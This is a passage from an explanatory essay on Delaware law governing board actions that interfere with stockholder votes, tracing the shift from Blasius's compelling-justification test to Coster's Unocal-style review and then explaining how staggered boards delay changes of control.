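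Blasius had asked for a simpler rule, under which any action taken mainly to thwart a stockholder vote would be automatically invalid. Allen agreed that this rule would be clear and predictable, and would protect voting more vigorously than any alternative. He rejected it because he could imagine a hard case. A bidder buys 25% of a company privately, then offers a low cash price for another 26%. It warns that it may never buy the rest, or may pay for it in junk bonds, so stockholders might sell cheaply for fear of something worse. Just before the offer closes, the directors find a buyer who will pay more, in cash, for every share. But the first bidder, with 51%, could veto that sale. Allen did not decide whether the directors could issue the second buyer enough new stock to remove the veto, but he thought the question close enough to rule out an automatic ban.

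He instead adopted a test from two 1987 decisions, under which directors who act mainly to interfere with a stockholder vote bear the heavy burden of showing a compelling justification. In one of those decisions, *Aprahamian v. HBO & Company*, directors postponed an annual meeting on the eve of the vote, when challengers appeared to hold proxies for a majority of the stock. The court ordered the meeting to go ahead. Atlas's directors had no compelling justification either. They faced a 9% stockholder who could not coerce anyone, and they had time to make their case to the other stockholders.

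Blasius lost the stockholder vote. Its proposals needed 1,486,293 consents, and each fell about 45,000 short, roughly 1.5% of the outstanding stock. The officials had treated more than 56,000 consents as revoked; otherwise, every proposal would have narrowly passed. Allen upheld the result but admitted that nobody could know what the stockholders had really wanted.

### When the challengers win their seats anyway

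In *Blasius* the new seats made it impossible for the challengers to win control in that vote. Liquid Audio's directors could argue that expanding the board had prevented nothing, because the challenger, MM Companies, won both seats up for election.

Liquid Audio sold software for distributing music over the internet. MM belonged to a group that held slightly over 7% of the stock, and it had twice offered to buy the company. The board had five seats divided into three classes, and two of the seats were up for election in 2002. MM nominated two people for those seats and proposed adding four more for its own candidates, which would have given it six of nine seats.

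In June, three days after MM filed its campaign materials, Liquid Audio announced a merger with another company and postponed its annual meeting indefinitely. The Court of Chancery ordered the company to hold the meeting on September 26. By mid-August, MM's two nominees were clearly going to win. On August 22, the directors enlarged the board from five seats to seven and appointed two people they had chosen. In September, the stockholders elected MM's two nominees but rejected the four additional seats.

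The directors testified that they feared resignations. On a board of five, MM's two directors would face three incumbents. If one incumbent resigned because of the conflict, the board would be split 2–2, and if two resigned, MM would control it 2–1. Either result might endanger the merger. Adding two allies would give the incumbents a 5–2 majority, which would still be 3–2 after two resignations.

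The Court of Chancery found that the board had acted mainly to reduce the influence of MM's directors, but it upheld the expansion. In the trial judge's view, the expansion had not significantly affected the vote because the stockholders had the same choices as before.

Holland (2003), writing for a unanimous Delaware Supreme Court in *MM Companies, Inc. v. Liquid Audio, Inc*, rejected that view. Stockholders are entitled to vote effectively, and two new directors' influence depends partly on how many others they must persuade. The expansion had cut MM's prospective share of the board from 40% to about 29% before its two nominees joined. Holland held that directors need a compelling justification when they act mainly to make a contested vote less effective, even if the challengers win seats or are not seeking outright control. Liquid Audio's directors had not shown one, so the court invalidated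 the expansion.

Holland assumed, without deciding, that Liquid Audio's directors were independent and had reasonable grounds to see a danger to the company. They still had to show a compelling justification before a court would consider whether their response was reasonable. The decision did not depend on any defect in the bylaws. The directors could validly enlarge the board and fill vacancies, but Holland objected to when and why they used those powers.

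The result seems right on the facts. The incumbents could largely have avoided the danger the directors described, since they could have kept their majority by not resigning. The stockholders had also chosen to give MM two seats but not control, and the expansion weakened that minority. But Holland did not say what loss of influence would be too small to matter. Adding one seat to a board of 15, for example, would reduce two challengers' share only from 13.3% to 12.5%.

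### Did the test decide anything?

The test's best-known critics were judges who had to apply it, including Allen. They first objected to the words "primary purpose". Almost anything a board does during a contest affects the vote, and a finding that the directors had acted mainly to interfere with it nearly decided the case against them. A judge who thought the directors had behaved acceptably therefore had a reason to find some other purpose.

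FindLaw's *Recent Developments In Judicial Review of Interference With Stockholder Franchise* describes several cases that ended this way, with the court applying the more forgiving test from *Unocal*, a 1985 takeover case. That test requires directors to show a real threat and a reasonable response.

| Case | What the directors did | Why *Blasius* did not apply |
|---|---|---|
| *Stahl v. Apple Bancorp* | Deferred an annual meeting after a 30% stockholder announced a takeover bid and a proxy contest | The delay did not stop anyone from voting effectively |
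| *Kidsco v. Dinsmore* | Delayed a proxy contest by 25 days | The directors wanted stockholders to consider a merger first |
| *H.F. Ahmanson v. Great Western* | Delayed an annual meeting by 50 days | Stockholders would still be able to vote fully |
| *Stroud v. Grace* | Required advance notice of nominations and let the board disqualify nominees | The directors owned most of the stock and faced no threat to their control |
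| *Unitrin v. American General* | Started a share buyback that would raise the directors' stake from 23% to 28% | A challenger could still win a proxy contest |

Allen himself decided *Stahl*, two years after *Blasius*. These outcomes are defensible, since most of the boards had delayed a vote or made it harder to win but had not determined its result in advance. But to decide whether the strict test applied, the judges had to examine the reasons for each measure and its effects, which gave them most of what they needed to decide the case.

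*Chesapeake v. Shore* (2000) shows the same problem in a case that the directors lost. Chesapeake and Shorewood, two packaging companies, wanted to merge. Strine wrote in the opinion that their boards disagreed only about which company should buy the other and who should run the combined company. Chesapeake planned to have Shorewood's stockholders amend the bylaws and replace the board. Shorewood's directors responded by raising the vote needed to amend the bylaws to two-thirds of the stock.

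Shorewood's management held 24%. If 90% of the shares had voted, everyone else would have held 66%, so Chesapeake would have fallen just short even with all their votes. Shortly before the trial, the directors lowered the requirement to 60%. With the same turnout, Chesapeake would still have needed about 91% of the votes that management did not hold.

Strine first applied *Unocal* and found the measure an unreasonable response to a mild threat. He then applied the stricter *Blasius* test, and inferred from the lack of any legitimate reason that the directors' primary purpose had been to defeat Chesapeake's campaign. This gave him a second ground for the same conclusion. Eleven days later, in another case, *Hills Stores v. Bozic*, the Court of Chancery called this kind of double review "unwieldy and redundant".

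The critics' second complaint was that almost no board could show a compelling justification. Strine (2007), in *Mercier v. Inter-Tel (Delaware), Incorporated*, pointed out that the phrase resembles the test American courts apply to laws that restrict political speech or classify people by race, and that governments seldom pass that test. He knew of one earlier decision in which directors had met the standard, *Hollinger v. Black*, where a controlling stockholder was trying to divert a sale opportunity that belonged to the company. The court in that case had already held that *Blasius* did not apply, and considered the justification only in case that holding was wrong.

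*Mercier* was a difficult case for a strict rule. Inter-Tel, which sold business phone systems, had agreed to a merger at $25.60 a share in cash. On the morning of the stockholder meeting in June 2007, the independent directors postponed the vote because they knew the stockholders would reject the merger, and feared that the buyer would then withdraw and the share price would collapse.

In August, nearly 72% of the shares voted supported the deal. Many large stockholders had changed their minds after the company reported poor results and credit became harder to get. The directors expected to lose their board seats if the merger succeeded, so they could hardly have postponed the vote to stay in office. Stockholder Vernon Mercier argued that they had nevertheless acted mainly to thwart a majority, and on the day of the postponement that was literally true.

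Strine upheld the delay because the directors had a legitimate aim, had acted reasonably and had left the stockholders free to reject the merger. He added that saving stockholders from the permanent loss of a good offer was a compelling justification, if the law required one. He also thought *Blasius* applied to too many kinds of vote. Directors are supposed to support the mergers and charter amendments they recommend, so they have good reason to campaign for them, but they have no comparable claim to choose who sits on the board.

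By then Allen had reached a similar view. *Function Over Form* (2001), which he co-wrote, concluded that the *Unocal* test could protect voting well enough if judges watched closely for manipulated elections and for well-meant measures that left stockholders with no real choice. The Delaware Supreme Court largely accepted the criticism in *Coster* (2023), where Seitz called the compelling-justification standard unworkable in practice.

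Judges could also protect voters without applying *Blasius*. *Chancery Court Declined to Apply Blasius* (2022) describes *Rosenbaum*, in which directors had rejected a rival slate for failing to comply with an ordinary advance-notice bylaw. Vice Chancellor Slights found that the case did not meet the conditions for *Blasius*, but he also rejected the directors' request that he defer to their business judgment. He used *Schnell* to review whether they had treated the challengers fairly.

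### The case for keeping it strict

Holland had defended the strict compelling-justification standard in *Liquid Audio* for much the same reason as Allen, that directors' power to manage depends on stockholders' freedom to replace them. He acknowledged that courts rarely apply the standard. That alone is a weak objection, since a rule against fixing elections should rarely come up if most boards obey it.

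A strict rule also lets lawyers give clearer advice. A lawyer could tell directors in Liquid Audio's position that adding two seats just before a contested election would almost certainly fail in court. Under a reasonableness test, the lawyer might say that the outcome depends on how serious the threat is, and directors who are about to lose an election tend to consider it serious.

Strine conceded that judges had mostly reached sensible results after *Blasius*, and that its great strength was to keep out of board elections the argument that directors may protect stockholders from voting unwisely. He also admitted that some decisions under *Unocal* had given reason to fear that its test was becoming the business judgment rule under another name. His alternative therefore depends on judges applying a reasonableness test more firmly than they sometimes had.

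The complaint about "primary purpose" is more convincing for postponed merger votes than for new board seats, because a delay can help voters learn more, whereas appointing two allies just before an election doesn't inform them. In both *Blasius* and *Liquid Audio*, the timing and the number of seats added made the purpose fairly plain, though the directors also largely admitted it. A better-advised board would keep minutes about its need for expertise in mining or finance, and a judge who knew that a finding of bad purpose would almost certainly defeat the board's action might be more reluctant to make one.

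A softer standard may weaken review in the clear cases. Soon after *Coster*, Youngwood, Waldman and colleagues, in *Reviewing Board Action Interfering With Director Elections or Stockholder Voting Rights*, doubted that showing a "legitimate threat" would be as demanding as showing a compelling justification.

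## The test Delaware courts have applied since 2023

In *Coster*, 35 years after *Blasius*, the Delaware Supreme Court stopped treating *Blasius* as a separate standard. It combined *Schnell* and *Blasius* into a single review with the structure of *Unocal*, the takeover case that many trial judges already preferred.

*Unocal* concerned directors who resist a takeover. They may be protecting the company from a bad offer or protecting their own jobs, and an outsider often can't tell which. The court therefore adopted enhanced scrutiny, which is stricter than the business judgment rule but does not presume that the directors did wrong. The directors must show that they had reasonable grounds to see a danger to the company and that their response was reasonable in relation to that danger. A response fails if it is coercive (it pressures stockholders into a particular choice) or preclusive (it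 leaves challengers no realistic chance of success). Otherwise it passes if it falls within a range of reasonable responses, even if the judge would have picked a different one.

### Two owners and no majority

Steven Schwat, Cornelius Bruggen and Wout Coster founded UIP in 2007, and each controlled a third of the shares. Bruggen gave up his shares in 2011, which left the other two with half each. After learning in 2013 that he had leukaemia, Wout Coster negotiated to sell his half to two senior employees, including Peter Bonnell, whom UIP had promised a stake more than once. They never completed a deal. Wout Coster died in 2015, and his widow, Marion, inherited his shares.

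Three years of talks about buying Coster out failed, and in April 2018 she called a stockholder meeting to elect new directors. Schwat, Bonnell and the finance chief, Stephen Cox, held three of the five seats on UIP's board, and the other two were empty. At meetings in May and June, Coster and Schwat blocked each other's motions, which left the three directors in office. After the May meeting, those directors eliminated the two empty seats by written consent.

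Coster then asked the Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian, an outsider who can act for a company when its stockholders are too divided to elect directors. She asked that the custodian have full authority over UIP's operations and management, rather than only the power to break the tie.

The board responded by selling Bonnell enough new stock to give him a third of the company. If UIP had started with 100 shares, 50 for each owner, it would have issued another 50. Coster's and Schwat's stakes each fell from a half to a third, but Schwat and Bonnell together now had two-thirds of the votes. The sale broke the tie, which removed the grounds for a custodian.

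Bonnell paid $41,289.67. The board had valued all of UIP's equity at $123,869, without a premium for control. The year before, Coster had sent the company a valuation of $7.3 million.

### Fair price, unfair purpose?

*Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Board Action that Has a Disenfranchising Effect*, by Weinstein, Richter and colleagues, traces the case through four rulings. In 2020 Kathaleen McCormick, then a vice chancellor, reviewed the sale for "entire fairness", Delaware's strictest standard, because Schwat and Bonnell had conflicts of interest. The standard requires a fair price and a fair process, and McCormick found both. She reasoned that a sale that passed the strictest test did not need to pass any others.

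The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2021. A fair price does not settle whether the board had a proper purpose, because a company can sell stock at a fair price to take away someone's vote. The court told McCormick to decide whether the directors had acted for inequitable reasons, as in *Schnell*. If they had not, she was to decide whether they had acted mainly to thwart Coster's vote, and if so, whether they had a compelling justification under *Blasius*.

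In 2022 McCormick found that the directors had three main motives: to keep and reward Bonnell, to end the custodian case and to weaken Coster's bargaining position. The last motive looks improper, but she held that the other two were genuine and that the directors had shown a compelling justification. Coster appealed again, arguing that McCormick had read *Schnell* too narrowly by applying it only to directors who had no good-faith reason for their actions.

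### What the directors must prove

Seitz upheld McCormick's ruling in 2023 and used the case to restate the law. His test applies when a board interferes with an election of directors, or with a stockholder vote in a contest for control. The directors have the burden of proof throughout.

Directors must first show a real threat to an important corporate interest, or to a significant benefit that the company could otherwise obtain. They cannot rely on a pretext or on the belief that they know better than stockholders what is good for stockholders. Their motives must also be proper, not selfish or disloyal. This part of the test covers the conduct that *Schnell* condemned.

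Directors who pass that stage must then show that their response was reasonable in relation to the threat, was limited to what was necessary to meet it, and did not deprive stockholders of a vote or coerce them into voting a particular way. Well-meaning directors like those in *Blasius* would now have to defend themselves mainly at this stage.

The most practical change under *Coster* is that directors must explain their actions whenever they interfere with a stockholder vote. A judge no longer has to find fault with their purpose, as *Blasius* required, before examining their reasons closely.

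(The legislature made large changes to the DGCL in March 2025, but Potter Anderson's *2025*, a law firm's annual review of Delaware corporate law, describes them as dealing with conflict transactions and stockholders' demands for records. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld them.)

### Why the sale to Bonnell survived

UIP earned its money by providing services to companies that owned buildings, and it owned many of those companies jointly with outside investors. Its directors said that appointing a custodian with broad powers would let the other parties terminate their service contracts with UIP. McCormick called this an "existential crisis", and Seitz accepted her finding.

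Coster replied that Schwat and Bonnell had little reason to fear termination, because they controlled many of the companies on the other side of those contracts. The record contained only excerpts from the contracts, but Bonnell testified that the main investor in each building, usually with a stake of 80% or 90%, held the right to terminate. This was fairly weak evidence from the side with the burden of proof, particularly since Bonnell was also buying the stock. But the Delaware Supreme Court sets aside a trial judge's findings of fact only when they are clearly wrong, and it found that these were not.

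Coster also argued that the directors could have made the same points in court and asked the judge not to appoint a custodian. Seitz answered that they did not have to take that risk. It is less clear why they could not have asked for a custodian with narrower powers, which would have been milder than diluting a half-owner. Weinstein and colleagues think Coster might have won if she had made that narrower request herself.

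The directors had better evidence that their response was reasonable. UIP had promised Bonnell equity long before the dispute, and Wout Coster had favoured a succession plan that included him. The directors had also passed over options that would have helped Schwat more, such as giving him a single extra share and with it outright control. This suggests they weren't just looking for the quickest way to beat Coster.

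Seitz held that the sale was not preclusive, because Coster could still win a vote by joining with either of the other owners, Schwat or Bonnell. The two men had no obligation to vote together and had disagreed about business before. Weinstein and colleagues point out that they seemed more likely to keep siding with each other than with her. After the sale, she could no longer block a vote on her own, though she could win one if either opponent changed sides.

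### When the rules themselves reveal the motive

The UIP directors convinced a judge that their good motives outweighed their bad ones. A year later, in *Kellner*, AIM's directors started with a stronger case but lost because the bylaws they wrote went much further than their stated purpose required.

Seitz agreed that the concealment in the earlier campaign against AIM's board threatened the board's ability to give stockholders accurate information. But the bylaws the directors adopted in March 2023 were not a sensible way to get that information.

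One provision required a nominating stockholder to disclose two years of agreements and understandings, including any among a loosely defined chain of associates and their relatives. The stockholder might not know some of these people, let alone what they had agreed. Another provision went back ten years and covered advice about investments in any public company. AIM's chairman called the relevance of that information "arguable". He also testified that if the directors had read the unintelligible share-ownership provision line by line, they would still be in the meeting.

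The Court of Chancery had rejected four of the six disputed bylaws and kept the two it thought reasonable. It then upheld the board's refusal to accept Kellner's nominees, partly by reviving an older version of one of the rejected bylaws. Seitz instead inferred from the unreasonable bylaws that the directors' main purpose was to defeat Kellner and stay in control, and that they had not really been trying to inform stockholders. He rejected all six bylaws because of that motive, including the two that had looked reasonable.

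When directors go too far, a judge can uphold the fair parts of their response only if their motive was proper. The same facts can bear on both motive and reasonableness, since overreach is some of the best evidence of why a board acted. This blurs the two stages of the test, but it seems realistic because directors rarely state in writing that they want to keep their seats.

(Kellner's own candidates did not get onto the ballot. He and his nominees had given misleading answers, and Seitz decided that the court should do nothing more for them.)

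### Removing seats before an election

*Coster* involved a sale of stock and *Kellner* involved nominations, but the same reasoning applies to the number of seats. An earlier case about Cogentix Medical gave later judges a model for this. The company had eight directors in three classes, with three seats up for election in May 2016. Some directors sided with Lewis Pell, who was planning a proxy contest, and the others with Robert Kill. According to Potter Anderson's *Pell v. Kill*, the board planned to shrink from eight seats to five before the meeting. Only one seat would then be up for election, and Kill's side would keep control 3–2 even if Pell's side won it.

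Laster (2016), in *Pell v. Kill*, blocked the plan the day before the scheduled meeting. He assumed that the directors were not seeking personal benefits (Justia, *Pell v. Kill*, 2016). They said they wanted to keep control long enough to find, vet and choose new independent directors after the meeting. Laster held that this was not a valid reason, because it let the directors rather than the stockholders decide who would sit on the board. He also did not accept their argument that a smaller board would be cheaper and more efficient.

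Pell had asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that holds matters in place until trial, so he did not have to prove his whole case yet. Halper and Beaman (2016) report in *The “Gimlet Eye” and Shareholder Voting* that Laster found a reasonable probability that the directors had meant to defeat the rival candidates.

In *Vejseli v. Duffy* (2025), Vice Chancellor David applied *Coster* to a very similar plan after a full trial. Ionic Digital had taken over the bitcoin-mining business of Celsius, a bankrupt cryptocurrency lender, and many of Celsius's creditors had become Ionic stockholders. They had never voted for a director, and they could not sell their shares because Ionic had not listed them and had restricted transfers. By early 2025, five of the eight original directors had left, and a group of stockholders wanted to replace more of them at Ionic's first annual meeting.

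Ionic's board then had six seats, two of them empty, and two seats were up for election. At 7:05 p.m. on February 6, the company's chief legal officer emailed the directors a written consent that set the meeting date and cut the board to five, leaving one seat up for election. She asked them to sign it that night. Ionic announced the date at 10:26 p.m. but did not mention the cut. The challengers nominated two people on February 14 and learned only later that they had been competing for one seat.

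The directors argued for the business judgment rule and relied on *Openwave* (2007), in which a board had removed seats almost two months before a proxy contest began. The court there deferred to the directors because they had acted on a clear day. David found that Ionic's directors had not done so. Stockholders had been campaigning against them since August, and the board had discussed "hostile activists" three weeks before the vote. One director had suggested hiring a firm to solicit proxies.

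Ionic's directors then had to prove their reasons, and several kinds of evidence told against them.

- They had not met to discuss the cut, so there were no minutes of any discussion. The written consent gave no reasons. The minutes of an earlier meeting did not mention the discussion that one director said had taken place there.
- Their explanation changed. They first told the court that the cut followed from ending a contract with a company that could appoint two directors. But ending that contract had taken the board from eight seats to six, not from six to five. They then said that they wanted to save money and avoid tied votes.
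- The cut did not prevent ties. Ionic had four directors before it and four afterwards, and would still have an even number until it hired a chief executive to fill the last seat.
- There was no record that they had considered other ways to save money.
- In text messages a few days after the vote, two directors and an outside lawyer wondered whom the challengers would nominate when they found out about the single seat. The lawyer joked that they would "go nuts".

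David thought the most believable explanation was a director's testimony that the board had feared it could not recruit a good candidate during a fight. But Laster had rejected much the same reason in *Pell*, and the stockholders could have filled the seat themselves. David held that the cut also failed as a response because it prevented challengers from winning two seats, and she ordered Ionic to restore the seat and accept new nominations.

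Better minutes would probably not have changed the result for Ionic's board. They could have shown that the directors discussed tied votes, but not that removing an empty seat would prevent ties. When a board gives a purpose for a change, it is useful to check whether the change would achieve it.

The same directors won the other half of the case. They had rejected the challengers' nominations because the notice left out agreements with two companies that owned no Ionic stock, were backing the campaign and wanted Ionic's business. One agreement, still partly in force, restricted the settlements the challengers could make with Ionic. David also applied *Coster* to this decision. She held that the directors wanted stockholders to know who was behind the candidates, and that the challengers could have complied with the bylaw. Ionic's board was in a much stronger position than AIM's because it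 had adopted the bylaw months earlier and had not written it to stop this group.

### A delay that left the choice open

*Mercier* is the best example of directors who changed the terms of a vote and still won in court. Inter-Tel had scheduled a stockholder vote on its merger for June 29, 2007. Potter Anderson's *Delaware Court Clarifies Judicial Standard of Review for Evaluating Director Actions* reports that Mihaylo, a dissident stockholder, proposed that the company borrow money to buy back up to 60% of its shares at $28 each, more than the merger price. It adds that ISS, which advises investors on how to vote, recommended voting against the merger ten days before the meeting.

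The independent directors postponed the vote by 25 days and set a new record date, the date that determines which stockholders can vote. Changing the record date can be a way to change the electorate, so it needed its own explanation. Strine upheld both changes, and Seitz's test in *Coster* closely follows the one he applied.

According to the law firm Dorsey (2007), it helped the directors that they were independent, that the delay was short, and that nothing forced stockholders to vote yes. The loss of the buyer, which the directors feared, could count as a threat under *Coster*, because a threat can include the loss of a significant corporate benefit.

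Inter-Tel's and Cogentix's directors both wanted stockholders to reach what the directors saw as a better result. But Inter-Tel's stockholders could still have voted no in July or August, while Pell's candidates could not have won seats that no longer existed, however many votes they received. *Mercier* does not protect every postponement. *Delaware Court Permits Delay of Merger Vote but Proposes New Standard* (2007) warned that a court might well strike down a delay in other circumstances. A board that postponed its own re-election until it had enough votes would be in a much weaker position.

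### One expansion, in September and in April

The hypothetical company described earlier has five directors, three of whom are up for election in May. In this example, it makes medical devices and wants to sell them in Europe. In June of the previous year, a committee of directors reports that nobody on the board knows European regulation. It hires a search firm, which finds two former regulators with no ties to the chief executive. In September the board expands to seven, appoints both, records its reasons and announces the change the next day. No stockholder has complained about anything by then, and the challengers do not appear until February.

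In a second version of the example, the committee makes the same report in June, but the board does nothing about it. The challengers nominate three candidates in February, and by April they are clearly going to win. The board then expands to seven seats and appoints two friends of the chief executive, one of whom once ran a sales office in Paris.

| | September | April |
|---|---|---|
| Which review applies? | Business judgment, because no contest is in sight | *Coster*, with the burden on the directors |
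| Is there a real threat or benefit at stake? | The company needs expertise to enter a new market | The need is real, but the board ignored it for ten months |
| Is the motive proper? | A judge would have little reason to doubt it | The timing and the choice of friends suggest that the directors want to keep control |
| Is the response reasonable? | The appointees fit the need | The board could have hired advisers or waited a few weeks |
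| Can stockholders still choose? | Challengers can plan for a board of seven | Challengers who expected three of five seats get three of seven |

In both versions the challengers hold three of the seven seats after the May election, but a court would very probably uphold the September expansion and strike down the April one. Directors may not change the board's size in order to defeat challengers, though the law does not guarantee challengers a board of any particular size.

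In a harder version that combines the two, the search firm finds the former regulators in January, the challengers appear in February, and the board appoints the regulators in April as it had always intended. The directors have good evidence of a proper motive, but they still have to explain why the appointments could not wait until after the May meeting, and the expansion still prevents the challengers from winning a majority there. The safer course, if the charter allows it, is to put both new seats on the May ballot and give everyone time to nominate candidates. The stockholders would then decide whether to elect the regulators.

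The date alone does not determine whether a board acted on a clear day. If the directors in September had already received a letter from an angry investor asking for the stockholder list, a judge might well find that the day was not clear. *Openwave* and *Vejseli* are both easy cases on this point, and neither shows exactly how much warning directors can have before a day is no longer clear.

### Did *Coster* weaken *Blasius*?

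The main complaint about *Coster* is that directors no longer have to show a "compelling" justification. *Coster* was also the first decision Weinstein and colleagues knew of in which a Delaware court upheld an action that had the effect of disenfranchising a stockholder in a contested board election. The court upheld the action even though the directors had acted partly to weaken that stockholder's position.

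The UIP result is weaker evidence for this complaint than it seems, because McCormick had already upheld the sale under *Blasius* in 2022. She arguably softened *Blasius* to do so by following *Pell*, in which Laster had said that "compelling" required only a closer fit between means and ends, but that only shows that the softening began before *Coster*. Haas and Laster had earlier predicted in *Another Blockbuster Merger Decision From Vice Chancellor Strine* that Strine's proposal to make reasonableness the only standard would cause much debate.

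Seitz's test is also tougher than ordinary *Unocal* review, which lets directors in a takeover case choose any response within a reasonable range. Under his test, directors who interfere with an election must do only what is necessary. The test may be stricter than *Blasius* in one respect. Under *Blasius*, a good enough justification could in principle excuse a board that blocked a vote, but Seitz wrote that a board's response "cannot deprive the stockholders of a vote", and he made no exception for serious threats.

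The later decisions fit this reading. AIM's directors lost even though they faced a real threat, and Ionic's lost over a single empty seat. These are only two cases, but they are the kind in which a weaker test should have helped the board. Weinstein and colleagues had predicted that the new wording would change few outcomes, partly because the facts of *Coster* were so unusual.

The meaning of "preclusive" is a greater concern. Seitz thought Coster still had a path to control because she might find an ally "at some point in the future", while Laster and David asked what stockholders could achieve at the next meeting. The difference matters a great deal for a staggered board, because incumbents who add two seats can nearly always say that the challengers may try again next year. *Pell* and *Vejseli* both involved staggered boards, and neither judge accepted a later election as a substitute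 for the seats the directors had removed. That seems the better view, since otherwise almost nothing a staggered board did would be preclusive.

The test is also weak against small dilutions. A board in Liquid Audio's position could now argue that it had precluded nothing, since the challengers won their seats, and that adding two directors was a reasonable protection against resignations. It should still lose, but *Blasius* would have ruled out that argument.

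Courts have also not settled how far the test reaches beyond elections and contests for control. Strine thought judges had other adequate tools for ordinary votes, such as their usual review of self-dealing. Weinstein and colleagues note that *Coster* did not resolve the point, because the case was about control. On any view, the test clearly applies when a board changes its own size during a contest for control.

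## Classified boards: how staggered terms delay a change of control

Atlas, Liquid Audio, Cogentix and Ionic all had classified boards before their contests began, so challengers could win only some of the seats in any one year. The judges in those cases objected to what the directors did during the contest, not to the staggered terms. Delaware has allowed staggered terms since 1899, and they can delay a challenger for a year or more without the directors changing any rules.

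### Who can stagger the terms

Section 141(d) of the Delaware Code allows a board to have up to three classes. The charter, the company's initial bylaws, or a bylaw adopted by the stockholders can create them, but a bylaw that the directors adopt later cannot. Directors who face election every year therefore cannot give themselves longer terms without a stockholder vote, even though they may be able to enlarge the board on their own.

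On a new three-class board, the first class serves until the next annual meeting, the second until the meeting a year later, and the third until the meeting a year after that. After these initial terms, stockholders elect each class for three years. The provision creating the classes can let the board assign sitting directors to them, and so decide who faces election first. Delaware law does not require equal classes, although most companies choose to have them. On a nine-seat board split 5–2–2, a challenger could gain a majority at one annual meeting by winning the five-seat class.

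Stockholders can repeal a bylaw that divides the board into classes, but if the classes are in the charter, the directors must propose the repeal first and may be unwilling to do so.

Staggered terms would achieve little if stockholders could remove the remaining directors right after an election. Section 141(k) normally lets the holders of a majority of the voting shares remove any director, with or without cause. On a classified board, they can do so only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. According to Deal Lawyers (2020), Delaware courts have set such a high threshold for cause that a would-be buyer cannot realistically gain control by removing directors. Rejecting a popular takeover bid would not normally count as cause.

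### Nine seats and two elections

Suppose a company has nine directors in three equal classes, and a challenger wins every seat it contests.

| After | Challenger's directors | Incumbents | Who controls the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first annual meeting | 3 | 6 | Incumbents |
| The second | 6 | 3 | Challenger |
| The third | 9 | 0 | Challenger |

A challenger needs about a year to win a majority if it appears just in time to nominate candidates for the first meeting, and about two years if it appears just after a meeting. If challengers are equally likely to appear on any day and meetings are 12 months apart, the average wait is about 18 months. The wait can be longer because a company can leave 13 months between annual meetings. According to *Doubling Down on Plain Language* (2017), most bidders will not hold a hostile offer open for that long.

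Cumulative voting, which few companies use, can mean that a challenger needs a third election to win a majority of the board. It lets stockholders put all their votes behind one candidate, so when three seats are up, anyone with more than a quarter of the votes can be sure of winning one. On a nine-member board with three classes, insiders with 34% of the votes would keep one seat in each class, leaving the challenger with only four seats after two elections.

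In *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (2002), Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian argue that having to win two board elections is a bigger obstacle for a bidder than the wait. Stockholders are reluctant to elect a bidder's nominees unless the bidder has committed to a price, and a price that looks good at the first election may look bad by the second.

In their example, a company is worth $100 a share today and will be worth either $130 or $70 in a year, with equal probability. The bidder could run it better, so it is always worth 20% more to the bidder. The bidder offers $110 and promises to keep the offer open for the year. If the value rises to $130, the stockholders refuse. If it falls to $70, they accept, and the bidder pays $110 for a share worth $84 to it. The bidder therefore loses $26 half the time and gains nothing the other half. Raising the offer to $130 doesn't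 help, because the stockholders would then accept either way, and the bidder would gain $26 if the value rose but lose $46 if it fell.

If there were a single election a year from now, the bidder could wait, see what the company was worth, and offer between $70 and $84 or between $130 and $156, depending on that value. Everyone could gain from the sale. The second election prevents the sale only because the bidder has to name its price before the first election.

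This depends on stockholders insisting on a firm price, which they do not always do. In 2010, the gas supplier Air Products won three seats on the board of its competitor Airgas with an offer that it kept extending and revising. But it never got control, and the three authors knew of no bidder that had fought through two proxy contests to win a board with effective staggered terms.

In June 1995, IBM launched a hostile bid for Lotus, a software company, and asked the stockholders to replace all six directors by written consent. IBM could seek to replace them all at once because Lotus did not have a staggered board. Lotus agreed to a slightly higher price within a week.

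In August 1996, U.S. Surgical offered $18 a share, almost 70% above the market price, for Circon, a medical-device company whose directors served staggered terms. U.S. Surgical won two board seats in October 1997 and planned to contest more in October 1998. But in June 1998 it agreed to sell itself to Tyco, which did not make hostile acquisitions, and withdrew its bid. Circon then sold itself to another company for 17% less than U.S. Surgical's original offer.

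### Ways around staggered terms

Bebchuk and colleagues call a staggered board "effective" only if challengers have no way to get around it. One way around it is to add seats, as incumbents do in the cases above. At the first annual meeting, the challenger in the nine-seat example could propose a bylaw enlarging the board to 13. If the stockholders passed it and elected the challenger's candidates to the four new seats and the three regular ones, the challenger would have seven of the 13 seats. Between annual meetings, when no regular seats are up for election, the challenger would need to add ten seats to win a majority, making a board of 19.

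Stockholders can get around a classified board by adding seats only if they can change the number of directors, which they cannot do alone if the charter fixes it. They must also be able to fill the new seats themselves. Otherwise, the incumbents could fill them with their own allies.

A high voting requirement can effectively block this approach without formally forbidding it. Circon's bylaws let the board set its own size, and changing them required the votes of two-thirds of the outstanding shares. Insiders held about 25%, so U.S. Surgical would have needed roughly 89% of the remaining shares. In a typical proxy contest, 10% to 15% of shares aren't voted.

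Challengers can also get around staggered terms if the charter lets stockholders remove directors without cause. Airgas's charter did, but only with 67% of the voting power. According to the Court of Chancery's 2011 opinion in *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc* (FindLaw), Airgas's officers and directors held about 11% of the stock, and another 12% had not voted in the last contested election. Air Products held 2%, so it needed to win more than 85% of the remaining shares. Neither side's expert on proxy contests could name a challenger who had ever done so.

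### *Airgas*: moving the meeting to shorten the terms

Air Products bid $60 a share for Airgas in February 2010 and had raised its offer to $65.50 by September. Airgas's directors called every bid "grossly inadequate". Airgas had nine directors in three classes, and on September 15 its stockholders elected Air Products' three candidates. They also voted for a bylaw that moved the next annual meeting to January 18, 2011, only four months later. If Air Products won three more seats at that meeting, it would control the board.

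The bylaw received 51.8% of the votes cast, but the votes of only 45.8% of the shares entitled to vote. Airgas's charter required 67% for any bylaw that conflicted with the staggered terms, so the dispute was over whether this one did.

Under the charter, a director's term ended at the annual meeting "in the third year following the year of their election". The Court of Chancery found the wording ambiguous and followed the usual rule of resolving doubt in favour of the stockholders' right to vote. The directors next up for election had been elected in 2008. A January 2011 meeting fell in the third year after that, so the court upheld the bylaw.

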